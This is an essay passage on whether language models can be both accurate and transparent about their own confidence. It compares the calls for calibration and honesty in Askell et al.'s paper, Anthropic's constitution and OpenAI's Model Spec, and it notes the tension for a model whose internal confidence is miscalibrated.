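Developers have called for both accuracy and faithfulness. Keeling and Street quote a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, which says that a model should give accurate information and also be "honest about itself and its internal state". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models likewise says that Claude should be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning. These two requirements agree only when the model's internal confidence is calibrated. A model with a spread like GPT-4.1's would have to choose between them, or explain that it tends to repeat its answers more often than it gets them right.

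OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, puts more weight on consequences. Its 2025 text tells models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should influence what the user does. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This is closer to Murphy's quality and value than to his consistency. A model could do well by this ranking if it had only learned which topics are hard, but to be transparent about its own confidence, it would have to tell the two obscure bridges apart.
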